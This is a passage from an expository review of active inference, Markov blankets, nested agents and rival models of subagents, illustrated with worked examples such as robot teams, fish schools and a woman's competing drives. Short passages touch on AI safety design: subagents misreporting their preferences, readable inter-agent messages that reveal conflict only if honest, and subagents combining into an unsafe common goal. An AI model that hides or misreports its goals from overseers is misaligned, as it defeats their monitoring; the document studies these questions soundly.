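Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, gave what he called a heuristic proof that a system with a blanket will appear to infer what is going on outside it. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, sets out a later version for engineers, with three assumptions. The system and its surroundings change through a regular drift plus random noise. Their states have a stable probability distribution, so that some states stay common and others stay rare. And a blanket separates the internal states from the external ones. Then, apart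 from a circulating motion that leaves the probabilities unchanged, the internal and active states, written together as α, drift according to

dα/dt ∝ ∇ ln p(α, y)

where y stands for the sensory states. The right-hand side points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest, so the system tends to return to the states it usually occupies. An animal whose temperature is nearly always 37 degrees will tend to warm up when it is at 36. Since surprise is −ln p, we can also describe this as reducing surprise.

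So far this only describes motion. To call it inference, we have to interpret the internal states as encoding a belief about the outside, for instance by treating one as a best estimate and another as the uncertainty around it. De Vries says that the dynamics don't require this interpretation, that others are possible, and that the designer of an artificial agent can choose among them.

### From cells to organs

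Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that blankets nest. Cells form tissues, tissues form organs, organs form organisms, and organisms live in social groups and ecosystems. They say that each of these things has a blanket if we can tell it from its surroundings, and that the blanket of a larger thing is made up of the smaller things and their blankets. They also require the behaviour of the whole to feed back on the parts and constrain them, which would probably exclude a random crowd.

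An organism's blanket also doesn't have to end at its skin. The water boatman, an insect, breathes underwater using air bubbles it traps in the hairs on its abdomen. Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of its blanket because the insect couldn't stay alive underwater without them.

They concede that they hadn't shown that nested blankets emerge by themselves. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (Palacios, Razi and colleagues, 2020) took up that question by simulating 16 identical cells. Each cell can become internal, active or sensory, and each type releases its own chemical signal. The signals fade exponentially with distance, to about 37% of their strength at one unit from the source and about 5% at three units.

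At first no cell has a settled type, but all the cells share the same prior beliefs about which signals each type should detect from other cells. An internal cell expects signals from internal and active cells, a sensory cell expects them from sensory and active cells, and an active cell expects them from all three types. Each cell infers its own type from what it detects, then moves around and releases signals until its predictions come true. The internal cells end up in the middle, surrounded by a layer of active cells and then an outer layer of sensory cells. Palacios and colleagues hadn't specified this arrangement or the number of cells of each type. In a second simulation, groups like this one organized themselves into a small organ with its own blanket.

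The layers are a real result, but they depend mainly on what the cells expect from the start. A blanket requires that internal and sensory cells don't signal to each other, and every cell already expects this. The simulation therefore shows that cells which expect to be part of a blanket can build one. Palacios and colleagues don't claim more, since they say that hierarchy won't emerge in just any set of coupled systems and that evolution has to supply suitable prior beliefs. The simulated world also contains only the 16 cells, so the outer layer has no environment to sense.

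### Layers of a model and members of a group

In this literature, "hierarchy" can mean either the layers of one agent's generative model or whole agents inside a larger agent. A layer, such as one that predicts the sound of rain on a window, has no preferences of its own, and all the layers serve one set of preferred outcomes. Nested agents each have their own Markov blanket, model and preferences, so they can disagree with the larger agent about which outcomes are preferable. For example, an employee can want a pay rise that the company doesn't want to give.

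Evidence for the first kind of hierarchy is not evidence for the second. Even if neuroscientists proved that the brain predicts its input in layers, the man with the alarm clock might still have only one set of goals. Kulveit's dispute with the reader who thought active inference implies a unified agent was partly about this distinction.

Kirchhoff and colleagues blur the distinction by describing the levels of the brain as nested blankets too. In their account, the predictions a level sends down are its active states, and the errors it receives from below are its sensory states. By that standard every level has a blanket, including the one that predicts drumming. If we want to reserve "subagent" for parts with goals of their own, we need a criterion other than having a blanket.

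### Making one agent out of two

De Vries describes how a set of coupled agents can count as one larger agent, drawing on earlier work by Friston and others. His running illustration is a robot football team, so let us take two robots that coordinate by radio. Each has internal, sensory, active and external states of its own. The first step is to divide all but the internal states into those that face outwards, towards the rest of the world, and those that face inwards, towards the other robot. The second step is to reassign them:

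| State of one robot | Example | Role in the team |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Its estimate of where the ball is | Internal |
| Outward-facing sensory | Its camera image of the ball | Sensory |
| Outward-facing active | A kick | Active |
| Outward-facing external | The ball and the opponents | External |
| Inward-facing active | What its radio transmits | Internal |
| Inward-facing external | The signal in the air between them | Internal |
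| Inward-facing sensory | What its radio receives | Internal |

The team's blanket thus consists of both robots' cameras and legs. The radios are part of each robot's own blanket but internal to the team, as is the signal passing between them, even though it travels outside both robots' bodies. The radio link carries signals within the team, roughly as a nerve does within an animal.

The reassignment is valid only under three conditions, which de Vries labels E1 to E3. Under E1, the agents may influence each other only through their blankets. One robot's internal states change what it transmits, the transmission changes the signal in the air, and the signal changes what the other robot receives, which in turn changes that robot's internal states. If the robots shared a memory chip, they wouldn't have separate blankets. If the opponents could listen in on the radio, the team's blanket would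 no longer separate it from the outside world, because the team's internal states would affect that world without passing through its legs.

E2 requires a separation of timescales. Each robot's estimates must settle much faster than the two robots affect each other, for example by updating 50 times a second while the robots exchange a message once a second. We can then replace the rapid fluctuations inside each robot with averages and describe the team by a few slowly changing quantities. The parts of a mind may not meet this requirement. In Sotala's workspace, subagents compete at every time step, so there is no obvious interval in which each could settle alone.

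E3 requires the team as a whole to have a stable probability distribution over its states. A team that improves all season doesn't strictly have one, and Wentworth's market doesn't either if wealth keeps drifting from one trader to another.

When all three conditions hold, the team's internal and active states follow the same equation as a single agent's, with the team's distribution in place of the individual's. If we interpret individuals as minimizing free energy, we can then interpret the team the same way.

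However, the conditions are mostly the single-agent assumptions applied to groups. E3 is again the assumption of a stable distribution, and E1 provides the blanket. The construction establishes that a group is an agent if it behaves like one in the required ways, but it doesn't identify which groups do. Unlike Harsanyi's weighted sum and the logarithmic pool, it also gives no formula for deriving the group's goals from its members' goals.

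This matters most when the members conflict. On this account, a system's apparent goals are the states it usually occupies. In Kulveit's alarm game, the man's two parts can get stuck setting the alarm for five and turning it off, although both would prefer a run at seven. If they stayed stuck long enough and met the other conditions, the pair would count as an agent whose goal is to set five o'clock alarms and turn them off. Two opposing football players might likewise form an agent whose goal is a stalemate. E1 to E3 don't distinguish the states a coalition wants from those its members can't escape, so the construction doesn't answer Ngo's objection that the theory neglects strategic conflict between an agent's goals.

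De Vries also argues that larger agents should respond almost deterministically to what they sense, because averaging over many members cancels out their random fluctuations. Any remaining uncertainty then concerns the environment, and he attributes the information-seeking term in expected free energy to this uncertainty. With 100 members whose fluctuations are independent, the average varies a tenth as much as one member does. But if the fluctuations of any two members have a correlation of 0.2, the average still varies 46% as much, and adding more members hardly reduces this. Members of a real group often react to the same events, so large groups won't necessarily be the nearly deterministic agents he describes. He presents no comparison with existing robot systems, and calls his contribution a theoretical and architectural case.

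*Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) uses category theory, the mathematics of how structures combine, to model nested agents. It replaces the Markov blanket with an *interface*, which specifies what an agent can do and what it can receive. The interface can depend on the agent's current state. Closing your eyes, for example, changes what you can receive. Smithe argues that ordinary active inference has no standard way to model someone getting on a bicycle, because it assumes that an agent's boundary never changes.

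In Smithe's framework, a *manager* agent joins several lower-level agents into one. It supplies each member with observations, receives the actions that member chooses, and gives the collective a single interface to the world, which hides the connections between members. A layered model inside one agent is a special case of this arrangement, so the same formalism covers both meanings of hierarchy. Smithe's collective needs a manager with its own beliefs and policy, much like a company. De Vries's team has only the two robots, which makes it more like a flock of birds. Smithe describes the paper as an announcement of work in progress, and its appendices sketch the structures without testing them.

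### Three groups that appear to infer something

Researchers who apply active inference to groups usually simulate several agents and watch how they interact. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) describes a less common approach of treating the group itself as the agent and asking what it infers. Heins mentions two earlier examples, one derived mathematically and one studied in simulation, and adds a third of his own.

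In the first, from 2022, Heins and four colleagues studied a network of *spins*, variables that can point up or down and that physicists use to model magnets. Each spin is an active inference agent that responds to the spins it is connected to. Heins and his colleagues showed analytically that the network as a whole performs inference under a *Boltzmann machine*, a model that assigns a probability to every combination of up and down spins.

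A network of three connected spins shows how this can work. Suppose each spin infers whether the right answer is up or down, using a model in which each neighbour is right 80% of the time. If both neighbours point up, the odds in favour of up are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. The spin then points up or down at random with those odds. One spin, A, also receives an outside signal that is right 90% of the time, and the signal is up.

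If the spins take turns to update, we can calculate how often the network visits each of its eight combinations. Each pair of spins pointing the same way multiplies a combination's weight by 4, and A pointing up multiplies it by 9. All three spins point up 76% of the time and all three point down 8% of the time. Spin C, which doesn't receive the signal, points up 82% of the time. Each spin encodes a belief only about its own direction, given its neighbours' current directions. The probability of a whole combination, given the signal, is represented only by how often the network visits it.

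The match between the two levels depends on how the spins update. If all three updated at once, or always took the likelier direction instead of choosing at random, the frequencies would differ from those the Boltzmann machine gives. Agents inside a brain or a company are unlikely to take turns this way, so the example proves that group-level inference is possible but doesn't suggest that it is common.

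The second example, *As One and Many* (Waade and colleagues, 2025), investigates a population of simulated active inference agents that can be mapped onto a single group-level agent. The mapping starts from the population's behaviour and infers the beliefs and preferences a single agent would need to act the same way. These need not match any member's. Suppose a committee of 11 decides by majority, and each member independently votes for running with probability 0.6. The majority rule amplifies the members' preference, so the committee chooses running about 75% of the time. A single agent fitted to the committee's decisions would therefore favour running by 3 to 1, although each member favours it by only 3 to 2.

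### What a school of fish knows about the dark

The third and most detailed example is a school of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. A single fish can't tell in which direction the water gets darker, but a school can find and follow a moving patch of shade. Heins bases his simulation on a 2013 model of this behaviour by Berdahl and colleagues. Each simulated fish swims faster in brighter water, at between 7.5 and 25 units of speed. It also aligns with its neighbours, moves towards them and avoids collisions. The fish on the darker side of the school slow down while the others keep going, which helps to turn the school towards the dark.

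None of these rules involves a belief, so unlike the spins, the fish are not active inference agents. If the school is an agent, it is made of parts that are not agents, much as Minsky thought a mind must, at some level, be made of parts that are not minds.

The differences in speed contain the information that each fish lacks. Say a fish slows by 2 units of speed for every extra unit of darkness. If one fish is three units east of another and swims 1.2 units slower, the water there is 0.6 units darker, so darkness increases by 0.2 per unit of distance towards the east. This pair tells us nothing about the north-south direction, but a third fish that is not in line with them does. In general, for fish i and j at positions xᵢ and xⱼ,

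vᵢ − vⱼ ≈ κ θ · (xᵢ − xⱼ) + noise

where θ is the direction and steepness in which darkness increases, and κ is negative because fish slow down in the dark. Heins applies this within four overlapping patches of the school, obtains an estimate of θ and a degree of certainty from each, and combines the four, giving more weight to the more certain ones. What the school infers, on his account, is θ.

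Heins simulated schools of seven sizes, from 4 fish to 256, with 64 runs at each size. He scored how well the estimated direction θ matched the true one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The whole school's estimate scored 0.97 with 64 fish but only 0.54 with 256, because a school that large covers water in which the gradient points in different directions. When he shuffled the speeds among nearby fish and changed nothing else, the score for 64 fish fell from 0.97 to 0.01. The estimate therefore depends on which fish are slow, not just how many.

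The uncertainty estimates were less accurate. In schools of 64 fish, the region that should have contained the true gradient 95% of the time contained it only 47% of the time. The patches overlap and neighbouring fish sample similar water, so combining the patches counts some evidence twice. When Heins assigned each fish to a single patch, the figure rose to 53%.

On average, the schools spent more time in the dark than they would have by chance, and this advantage grew with the size of the school. It grew less steeply when Heins removed the fish's tendency to align and stay together. A formula based on how well the model's predicted headings match the gradient accounts for about 90% of the variation in this advantage across group sizes. However, Heins chose the model partly because it did well on the same runs, so this figure is probably too high. The model was better at predicting where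 small schools would swim next than where large ones would.

These results show that the school's movements contain good information about the gradient, but they leave open whether the school, rather than Heins, infers it. A climatologist can work out past rainfall from a forest's tree rings, but we wouldn't say the forest had inferred it. The school differs from the forest in that it also swims towards the dark, but the simple rules of movement fully explain this. Heins calls it a hypothesis that the school's dynamics carry out the inference. He describes a more direct test, in which researchers would identify physical quantities in the school that correspond to the belief, then check that these change as Bayesian updating requires when the light changes. Until someone does this, we can attribute the belief only to Heins's analysis, though he has specified observations that would count against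 the hypothesis.

### Are the boundaries in the world?

Bruineberg and colleagues raised a similar objection to Markov blankets in general. They argued that a blanket is originally a property of a modeller's network, and that writers on active inference came to treat it as a real boundary without justifying this. The network for the man with the alarm clock shows why the difference matters. If we leave out his bedtime, the arrow from the film goes directly to oversleeping and the film becomes part of the blanket, even though nothing about the man or the film has changed.

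Defenders can point to cases where the boundary seems independent of anyone's description. A cell whose membrane breaks down soon stops existing as a separate thing, which Kirchhoff and colleagues describe as the loss of its blanket. Palacios and colleagues argue that when things can influence only what is near them, as in most of biology, the statistical boundary coincides with a spatial one. This is a good reply for cells, but it is less convincing for a company, whose employees may be on different continents, or for a subagent in a brain, where connections run over long distances. Engineers can mostly ignore the question because they decide what a robot's sensors and actuators are.

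Biehl and colleagues made a more technical objection, that some of the theory's derivations fail. The step from physical separation to statistical independence needs care. Friston reasoned in 2013 that short-range forces make distant systems independent once we know the states between them. In a house, for example, the outdoor air affects only the wall, and the wall affects only the room, so the wall looks like a perfect blanket. But suppose we know the wall's current temperature and find that the room is warmer than we would expect. The wall was probably warmer earlier and has been cooling, which suggests that it is colder outside. The room's temperature therefore still gives us information about the outdoor temperature, even when we know the wall's current temperature.

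If all three temperatures respond equally quickly and are subject to equal random disturbances, the correlation between indoors and outdoors at a given wall temperature is small, about −0.04, but the definition requires exactly zero. The correlation remains because the indoor temperature still reflects the wall's past temperatures, which can't be fully inferred from the wall's present temperature. An organism with a memory retains far more of its past than a room does, so the problem could be worse for the systems the theory is mainly meant to describe.

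One way to meet this objection is to assume the blanket instead of deriving it. In de Vries's version, independence is one of three assumptions, and the conclusion holds only for systems that satisfy it. This protects the argument from the objection but narrows its scope, since we can no longer infer from a membrane or a skin that an organism qualifies. Another option is to accept approximate blankets. A correlation of −0.04 may be too small to matter in practice, but having a blanket then becomes a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how large a correlation is too large.

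### Pendulums and other unlikely agents

Even a perfect blanket may not be enough to make something an agent. Kirchhoff and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the example of two pendulum clocks that hang from the same movable beam and gradually synchronize through it. The beam is a Markov blanket between the clocks. Because the motion of one clock reveals the motion of the other, each fits the formal description of a system that infers what is on the far side of its blanket, though hardly anyone would call a pendulum an agent.

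They reply by distinguishing *mere* active inference, which the pendulums perform, from *adaptive* active inference, which requires a model of the future. An adaptive system predicts what would happen under different actions and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. An animal that can't swim keeps away from a riverbank because it expects trouble if it falls in. A pendulum would be adaptive if it could jump from beam to beam in search of other pendulums.

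This agrees better with ordinary judgements, and with Dennett's test. Attributing beliefs to an animal near a river helps us predict what it will do, whereas physics is enough to predict the motion of a pendulum. However, we are now identifying agents almost entirely by their ability to compare possible futures, and very little by their blankets. Kirchhoff and colleagues also say that a pendulum differs from an organism because the pendulum's present state alone determines what it does next. But the same is true of an animal described in complete physical detail, because its present state includes its memories. The difference must be whether we can interpret part of that state as predictions about actions not yet taken, and this may depend on who is interpreting it.

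The distinction also applies to groups, where there is less evidence. E1 to E3 can hold for a pair of clocks as easily as for a team. The 16 cells respond to the signals around them and the three spins respond to their neighbours, but none of them has a model of several possible futures for the group. Heins shows that, under certain conditions, one can read the school's turn towards the dark as choosing the best next step, but he looks only one step ahead and hasn't tested whether the school's dynamics perform that optimization. A company that draws up two budgets for next year and picks one is a much clearer case of a group that compares futures. We can recognize it as an agent from its plans, without finding its blanket.

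## What the accounts share and where they differ

The accounts are easier to compare if they all describe the same mind. Suppose a woman has a free Saturday and a half-finished essay. She can rest all day, work all day, or work in the morning and rest in the afternoon, which we can call the compromise. One of her drives, A, mostly wants rest, and the other, B, mostly wants work. As in the model of Lee and colleagues, each drive is a probability distribution, and its utility for an option is the natural logarithm of that option's probability:

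| Option | Drive A | Drive B | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.51 | −3.00 |
| Compromise | 0.35 | 0.35 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| Work | 0.05 | 0.60 | −3.00 | −0.51 |

The compromise falls between each drive's best and worst options, but much closer to the best. If she switches from rest to the compromise, A loses 0.54 and B gains 1.95.

### Vetoes, contracts and ballots

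Wentworth's committee would stay wherever it started. If the woman is resting, A vetoes both alternatives, and if she is working, B does. If she has settled on the compromise, B vetoes rest and A vetoes work. The committee doesn't rank any of the three options above another. *Why Not Subagents?* calls preferences strongly incomplete only if they rank at least one pair of options, so the committee's preferences don't meet that definition.

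If we count lotteries as options, we get a ranked pair. A coin flip between rest and work is worth −1.75 to each drive, so both prefer the compromise to the flip. Rest and the flip are unranked, because A prefers rest and B prefers the flip. The preferences are now strongly incomplete, and a contract can help. Suppose she is equally likely to begin a Saturday on the sofa or at her desk, and then gets one chance to switch to the compromise. With both vetoes in place, each drive's expected value is −1.75. If both agree in advance not to veto the compromise, it rises to −1.05.

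A gains from this contract only if the chance of starting on the sofa is below 78%, and B only if it is above 22%. If the chance is 90%, the drives can still agree to a randomized version in which B always waives its veto and A must waive its own with a fixed probability. Both gain if that probability is between about 3% and 40%.

Ngo's random ballot can also lead to the compromise. If each drive has half the votes and votes for its favourite, the woman is equally likely to rest or work. If both vote for the compromise instead, each gains 0.70. Ngo worries that voters will make threats, but threats have no effect here because each drive's favourite is already the other's worst option.

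The drives still need a way to enforce their bargain. If A breaks it by voting for rest while B votes for the compromise, A's expected utility rises to −0.78 and B's falls to −2.02. Each drive does better by voting for its favourite, whatever the other does. Without enforcement, the ballot is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, and the drives end up with the coin flip.

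A single agent with these incomplete preferences wouldn't need a contract to avoid the coin flip. Under Petersen's rule, it would reject the flip but could choose rest, work or the compromise. So avoiding plans that are worse for both drives isn't enough to select the compromise.

### Pooling the drives

Equal logarithmic pooling gives √(0.60 × 0.05), or about 0.17, for both rest and work, and 0.35 for the compromise. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives probabilities of about 0.50 for the compromise and about 0.25 each for rest and work.

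Each drive's expected utility is −1.40 under the pool, compared with −0.82 under its own distribution, so both are about 0.58 nats worse off. Different weights wouldn't solve this, because no distribution over the three options would leave both drives better off than their own distributions do. Even choosing the compromise every time gives each drive only −1.05, and any shift from there that raises one drive's expected utility lowers the other's by more than three times as much.

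By the contract's standard, however, the pool is an improvement, because each drive gets 0.35 more than from the coin flip. The welfare gap compares the pool with a drive having sole control of the woman's body, while the contract compares the deal with what would happen without one. The welfare gap would suit two companies considering a merger, since each could go on alone, but two drives in one person can't both have sole control. The contract's baseline is therefore more useful for judging whether the drives have a reason to cooperate.

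Here are the results of several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Rest | Compromise | Work | Each drive's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes, with an even chance of starting at rest or work | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.75 |
| Random ballot, each drive voting for its favourite | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.75 |
| Equal linear pool | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.325 | −1.51 |
| Sotala's workspace | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | −1.49 |
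| Equal logarithmic pool | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.40 |
| Contract or bargained ballot | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.05 |

The row for Sotala's workspace assumes that each drive splits its votes in proportion to its probabilities and that an intention must win three steps in a row. Minsky's theory doesn't give probabilities, but it allows a result that isn't in the table, in which the deadlocked drives lose control and the woman goes to find something to eat.

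The drives are the same in every row of the table, but the chance of a compromise ranges from zero to one. This supports a remark by a participant in the discussion of Wentworth's committee model, that behavior depends mostly on the structure in which subagents interact rather than on the subagents themselves. Someone who knew only the woman's drives could predict very little about how she spends Saturday.

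### One agent with the pooled preferences

We can instead model the woman as a single active inference agent that prefers outcomes according to the pooled distribution. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) describes such agents as minimizing risk and ambiguity. Risk is how far a plan's likely outcomes diverge from the outcomes the agent prefers, and ambiguity is how unreliably its observations indicate the state of the world. The woman can tell whether she is working, so there is no ambiguity. The risk is 0.69 for the compromise and 1.39 for either rest or work, so the agent chooses the compromise.

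This description doesn't show the conflict, because it contains only the probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. It would fit equally well a woman whose two drives both had these preferences. Calculating the pool does produce a measure of the conflict, but the rescaling removes it. If the drives agreed, the three results would add up to 1 before rescaling. Here they add up to about 0.70, and the negative logarithm of this total, 0.36, is the average divergence from the pool to the drives.

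This lost information matters if one drive becomes weaker. Suppose a long holiday reduces A's weight from 0.5 to 0.2. The pool then gives rest 0.10, the compromise 0.44 and work 0.46, so work becomes the most likely choice. If the drives had agreed, changing their weights would have had no effect. A one-agent model could match the new behaviour by making her preferences depend on how rested she is, but only the two-drive model lets us work out that dependence in advance, provided we can measure the weights independently.

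The single agent also finds the coin flip almost as attractive as the compromise, with a risk of 0.698 against 0.688, even though each drive prefers the compromise by 0.70. If each drive moved one percentage point of probability from the compromise to its favourite, the agent would choose the flip, while both drives would still prefer the compromise by 0.67. The agent would then go against a preference that both drives share, which a weighted sum of their utilities could never do. In active inference, uncertainty about a plan's outcome lowers its risk, whereas an expected-utility maximizer with the same pooled preferences takes the compromise in both cases.

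Ngo's idea of judging plans by how far they diverge from the ballot can have the same problem in a more extreme form. If both drives vote for their favourites, the coin flip matches the ballot perfectly. The compromise is infinitely bad under the Kullback–Leibler measure, because neither drive voted for it. The drives would therefore have to bargain before the ballot, since evaluating plans afterwards can't recover the compromise, even though both prefer it to the flip.

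In his interview with Filan, Kulveit compared active inference to physics in the 1920s, when it was unclear which formulations of quantum mechanics were equivalent. Expected utility and expected free energy can look equivalent once we translate probabilities into utilities, but a slight change in the drives is enough for them to lead to different choices about, for example, how to spend a Saturday.

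### A blanket around both drives

A Markov blanket around the two drives would mark the boundary of the pair. The woman's senses and muscles would separate the pair from the rest of the world, and signals between the drives would be internal. But the blanket wouldn't determine the drives' weights or whether they vote, bargain or veto. This account treats a system's usual states as its goals, so drives with a contract would form an agent that wants the compromise, while the same drives without one might form an agent that wants equal amounts of rest and work.

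A separate Markov blanket around each drive would be more informative. If drive A's internal states were independent of drive B's once we knew the signals between them, that would be some evidence that the drives are distinct parts rather than two factors we chose to split one distribution into.

Engineers can build such boundaries into a system. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) proposes using the idea of Markov blankets to combine specialized agents into hierarchies, with the agents' beliefs and goals written in natural language. If A and B were agents in such a system, a person could read their messages and notice the conflict that the pooled preferences hide, but only if the messages were complete and honest.

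### The eight accounts compared

For each account, the table below includes an observation that would count against it. Testing the more flexible accounts would require deciding in advance what the parts are and how to measure their influence.

| Account | What a part is | What the parts trade in | How conflict appears | Are parts and whole the same type? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
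| Minsky's agencies | A simple process, or a group of them | Switching each other on and off | The agency in charge loses control | No, the simplest parts have no goals | Long deadlocks that don't weaken the agency in charge |
| Wentworth's committee and market | A utility maximizer | Approval, or goods | The group refuses to move | A committee can be, a market usually isn't | A system that keeps paying to return to where it started |
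| Wentworth and Lorell's contract | A utility maximizer that can bind itself | Promises not to use a veto | The parts miss joint gains | Nearly, since the group gets a utility function over sure outcomes | Parts that could easily make a deal but keep missing joint gains |
| Sotala's workspace | A learned response, or a cluster of beliefs and emotions | Votes on what enters consciousness | One intention blocks or replaces another | No | Avoidance that doesn't change when the memory behind it does |
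| Kulveit's predictive subagents | A subprogram that predicts a desirable value for a variable | Prediction error | Inaction, or an equilibrium that is bad for every part | Not yet, but this is his aim | Stable exchange rates between money, time and friendship, whichever part is active |
| Ngo's coalition | A roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals | Bets, bids and votes | Exaggeration and threats | Mostly, though the auction is incomplete | Parts that could gain by exaggerating but never learn to |
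| Lee and colleagues' pool | A probability distribution | Weighted log-probabilities | Parts do worse than they would alone | Yes | Removing a part has effects that the remaining pool doesn't predict |
| Nested active inference | A system with its own blanket and model | Signals across blankets | The group gets stuck, which looks like a goal | Yes | Parts that still depend on each other once we know the states of their blankets |

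### Where the accounts converge

Several of the accounts rely on a weighted sum of utilities. Harsanyi's theorem gives a group's utility in this form, and the logarithmic pool is the same sum turned back into probabilities. For the woman, the sum favours the compromise when A's weight is between 22% and 78%. The same limits apply to the starting odds for the simple contract and to A's share of the votes for a deal on the ballot. The limits match exactly only because the two drives are mirror images. But any efficient deal between parts that share beliefs and can use lotteries maximizes some weighted sum, as when two AIs merge.

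The averaging of predictions in active inference fits this pattern too. One of the woman's priors might predict that she will start work at nine, with precision 1, and another at eleven, with precision 3. If both predictions are bell curves, a logarithmic pool with equal weights peaks at half past ten, which is also their precision-weighted average. Wentworth's market is a partial exception, because its weights change as wealth moves between traders.

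Kulveit's account, Ngo's account, the pooling model and nested active inference also treat goals as predictions. Minsky's difference-engine is a precursor of this idea, since it acts to bring about the state it describes. The other accounts keep a part's predictions separate from its goals.

One of Ngo's readers suggested separating expectations from preferences by giving an agent two probability distributions over the same events, one for how likely they are and one for their "shouldness". An event's value is its shouldness divided by its probability. Suppose the woman expects to work with probability 0.6, and to rest or compromise with probability 0.2 each. If the shouldness is 0.2 for work, 0.5 for rest and 0.3 for the compromise, their values are about 0.33, 2.5 and 1.5. She expects to work but would rather rest, which the pooling model can't represent when it derives utilities from predictions.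 The reader admitted that bets about shouldness are harder to settle, because what should happen would depend partly on what the coalition eventually decides.

We shouldn't treat this convergence as independent confirmation, because Kulveit, Ngo, and Lee and colleagues all draw on active inference, and Ngo also co-wrote the pooling model. Harsanyi derived the weighted sum differently, but his theorem concerns what a group's preferences must be if they meet his conditions. It isn't evidence that brains or neural networks add up the utilities of their parts.

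Kulveit and Ngo, like Friston and his collaborators, are also looking for a scale-free theory. *Notes on Compositional Agency* gives a reason to doubt that large groups resemble their members. It conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people can't communicate well enough to have complex values, so they coordinate on the simplest shared goal, the group's survival. It suggests that smaller groups can avoid this, and gives the example of Kongō Gumi, a company that has lasted for almost 1,500 years and was a fairly small family business for most of that time.

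The evidence is a handful of examples chosen to fit, and Kongō Gumi's long survival could equally show that a small company also put survival first. But limits on communication could plausibly make goals change with size. Two drives can form their pool by exchanging only three numbers each, while a country can't collect and combine everything its citizens care about. A theory could still describe countries and drives with the same type of object, but its predictions would have to account for those limits.

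### Parts that misreport

The logarithmic pool assumes that each drive reports its real distribution. Suppose A instead reports 0.90 for rest, 0.09 for the compromise and 0.01 for work, while B remains honest. The pool now gives rest 0.45, the compromise 0.38 and work 0.17. A's expected utility, measured by its real preferences, rises from −1.40 to −1.13, while B's falls to −1.84. If B exaggerates in the same way, the compromise falls to 0.32 and each drive's expected utility is −1.53, which is worse than if both had been honest.

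Whether this is a serious problem depends on what the parts can do. Lee and colleagues define a subagent as a distribution, so there is no separate report that could be false. A neural network component whose output is added to the others' may also be unable to misrepresent itself. But according to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, Ngo has suggested that a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. By that standard, drives that can't exaggerate aren't subagents. Ngo's coalition and the pool may therefore be models of different kinds of part rather than rival models of the same kind.

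Misreporting can also undermine contracts. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's argument pointed to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item. Under fairly general conditions, no voluntary trading procedure can guarantee every mutually beneficial trade without an outside subsidy. Two drives that can't verify each other's preferences might fail to reach the compromise for the same reason.

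### Two kinds of veto

Wentworth's committee and the logarithmic pool both seem to give parts a veto, but with nearly opposite effects. A committee member vetoes changes, which keeps in place whatever is already happening. In the pool, a drive that gives an option zero probability rules it out, whatever the woman is already doing. If A gave zero probability to work and B gave zero to rest, she would always choose the compromise. Lee and colleagues exclude zeros from their model, but very small probabilities have a similar effect. If each drive lowered its least favourite option from 5% to 0.5% and added the difference to its favourite, the chance of the compromise would rise from 50% to about 76%.

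An experimenter could tell a veto committee from a pool by making each part dislike the other's favourite more. This should push a pool towards the middle, but it would not make a veto committee any more likely to move.

### Is unity assumed or achieved?

A single active inference agent is unified by definition. The logarithmic pooling model also assumes a combined distribution, and the question is whether the members gain from it. Wentworth's committee always obeys its unanimity rule. In the contract argument and in Ngo's theory, the parts have to reach an agreement and keep it. Sotala treats unity as a matter of degree that depends on how evenly the votes are spread and whether the subagents have come to agree.

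Subagents can produce a poor result even when they never fight over a decision. One of Ngo's simplest procedures puts each subagent in sole charge of one type of decision. If A decides what the woman does on Saturdays and B decides on Sundays, she rests all of Saturday and works all of Sunday. A and B each average −1.75, although both would prefer the compromise on both days.

Another of Ngo's readers thought that a single agent could behave like a coalition without containing one. It could work out what some set of agents would agree on and commit in advance to following that agreement. The woman, for example, might imagine how her drives would bargain and then choose the compromise. This would give the right result on an ordinary Saturday, but she would still have to decide which agents to imagine and how much weight to give them.

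Unity isn't always desirable either. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* suggests that a mind made of limited subagents, which interact only with their neighbours and don't care about the outside world, might be a safe design for an AI. It would be safe only if the subagents didn't combine to pursue a common goal in the world, and they might combine in this way if they could make contracts.

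### Must every part be an agent?

A reader of *Why Subagents?* saw only two options if we explain an agent by its subagents: every subagent has subagents of its own, or we should abandon the concept of agency. The reader suspected that this was a false choice. Minsky avoided both options by making the parts simpler at each level until nothing agent-like remained.

The biologist Michael Levin also rejects a sharp line between agents and everything else. *Notes on Compositional Agency* interprets him as saying that if we could score agency on a scale, a system's parts would score slightly lower than the whole. A and B could then be slightly less agent-like than the woman, and their own parts less agent-like still. This fits Ngo's expectation that subagents get simpler at lower levels, but not his suggestion that situational awareness separates subagents from other parts. It also makes the claim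 that all agents contain agents harder to disprove, because almost any component will score above zero.

Levin's answer is to run experiments. *Some predictions about the evolution and qualities of AI* describes his view that the right level of agency to attribute to a system is whichever gives the most efficient prediction and control. If offering the woman's drives a deal gets her to the compromise, it is useful to treat them as agents that bargain. If the offer makes no difference, but a good night's sleep changes how much she works just as the pool predicts, weights and probabilities are enough.

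### Several notions of agent

Some writers doubt that the search should end in a single theory of agency. Their example is a colony of harvester ants, whose foragers follow and reinforce chemical trails to food. An economist can describe the colony as a market in which strong trails act like price signals, a biologist as a single organism that adapts to survive, and a cognitive scientist as a system that processes information and stores memories in its trails. They argue that each notion of agency developed to solve a different prediction problem, and that some may conflict when applied to the same system. They want to trace how the notions are related, much as biologists trace the ancestry of species, so that researchers know which ones they can safely combine. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also argued that whether something is an agent depends on the frame of reference.

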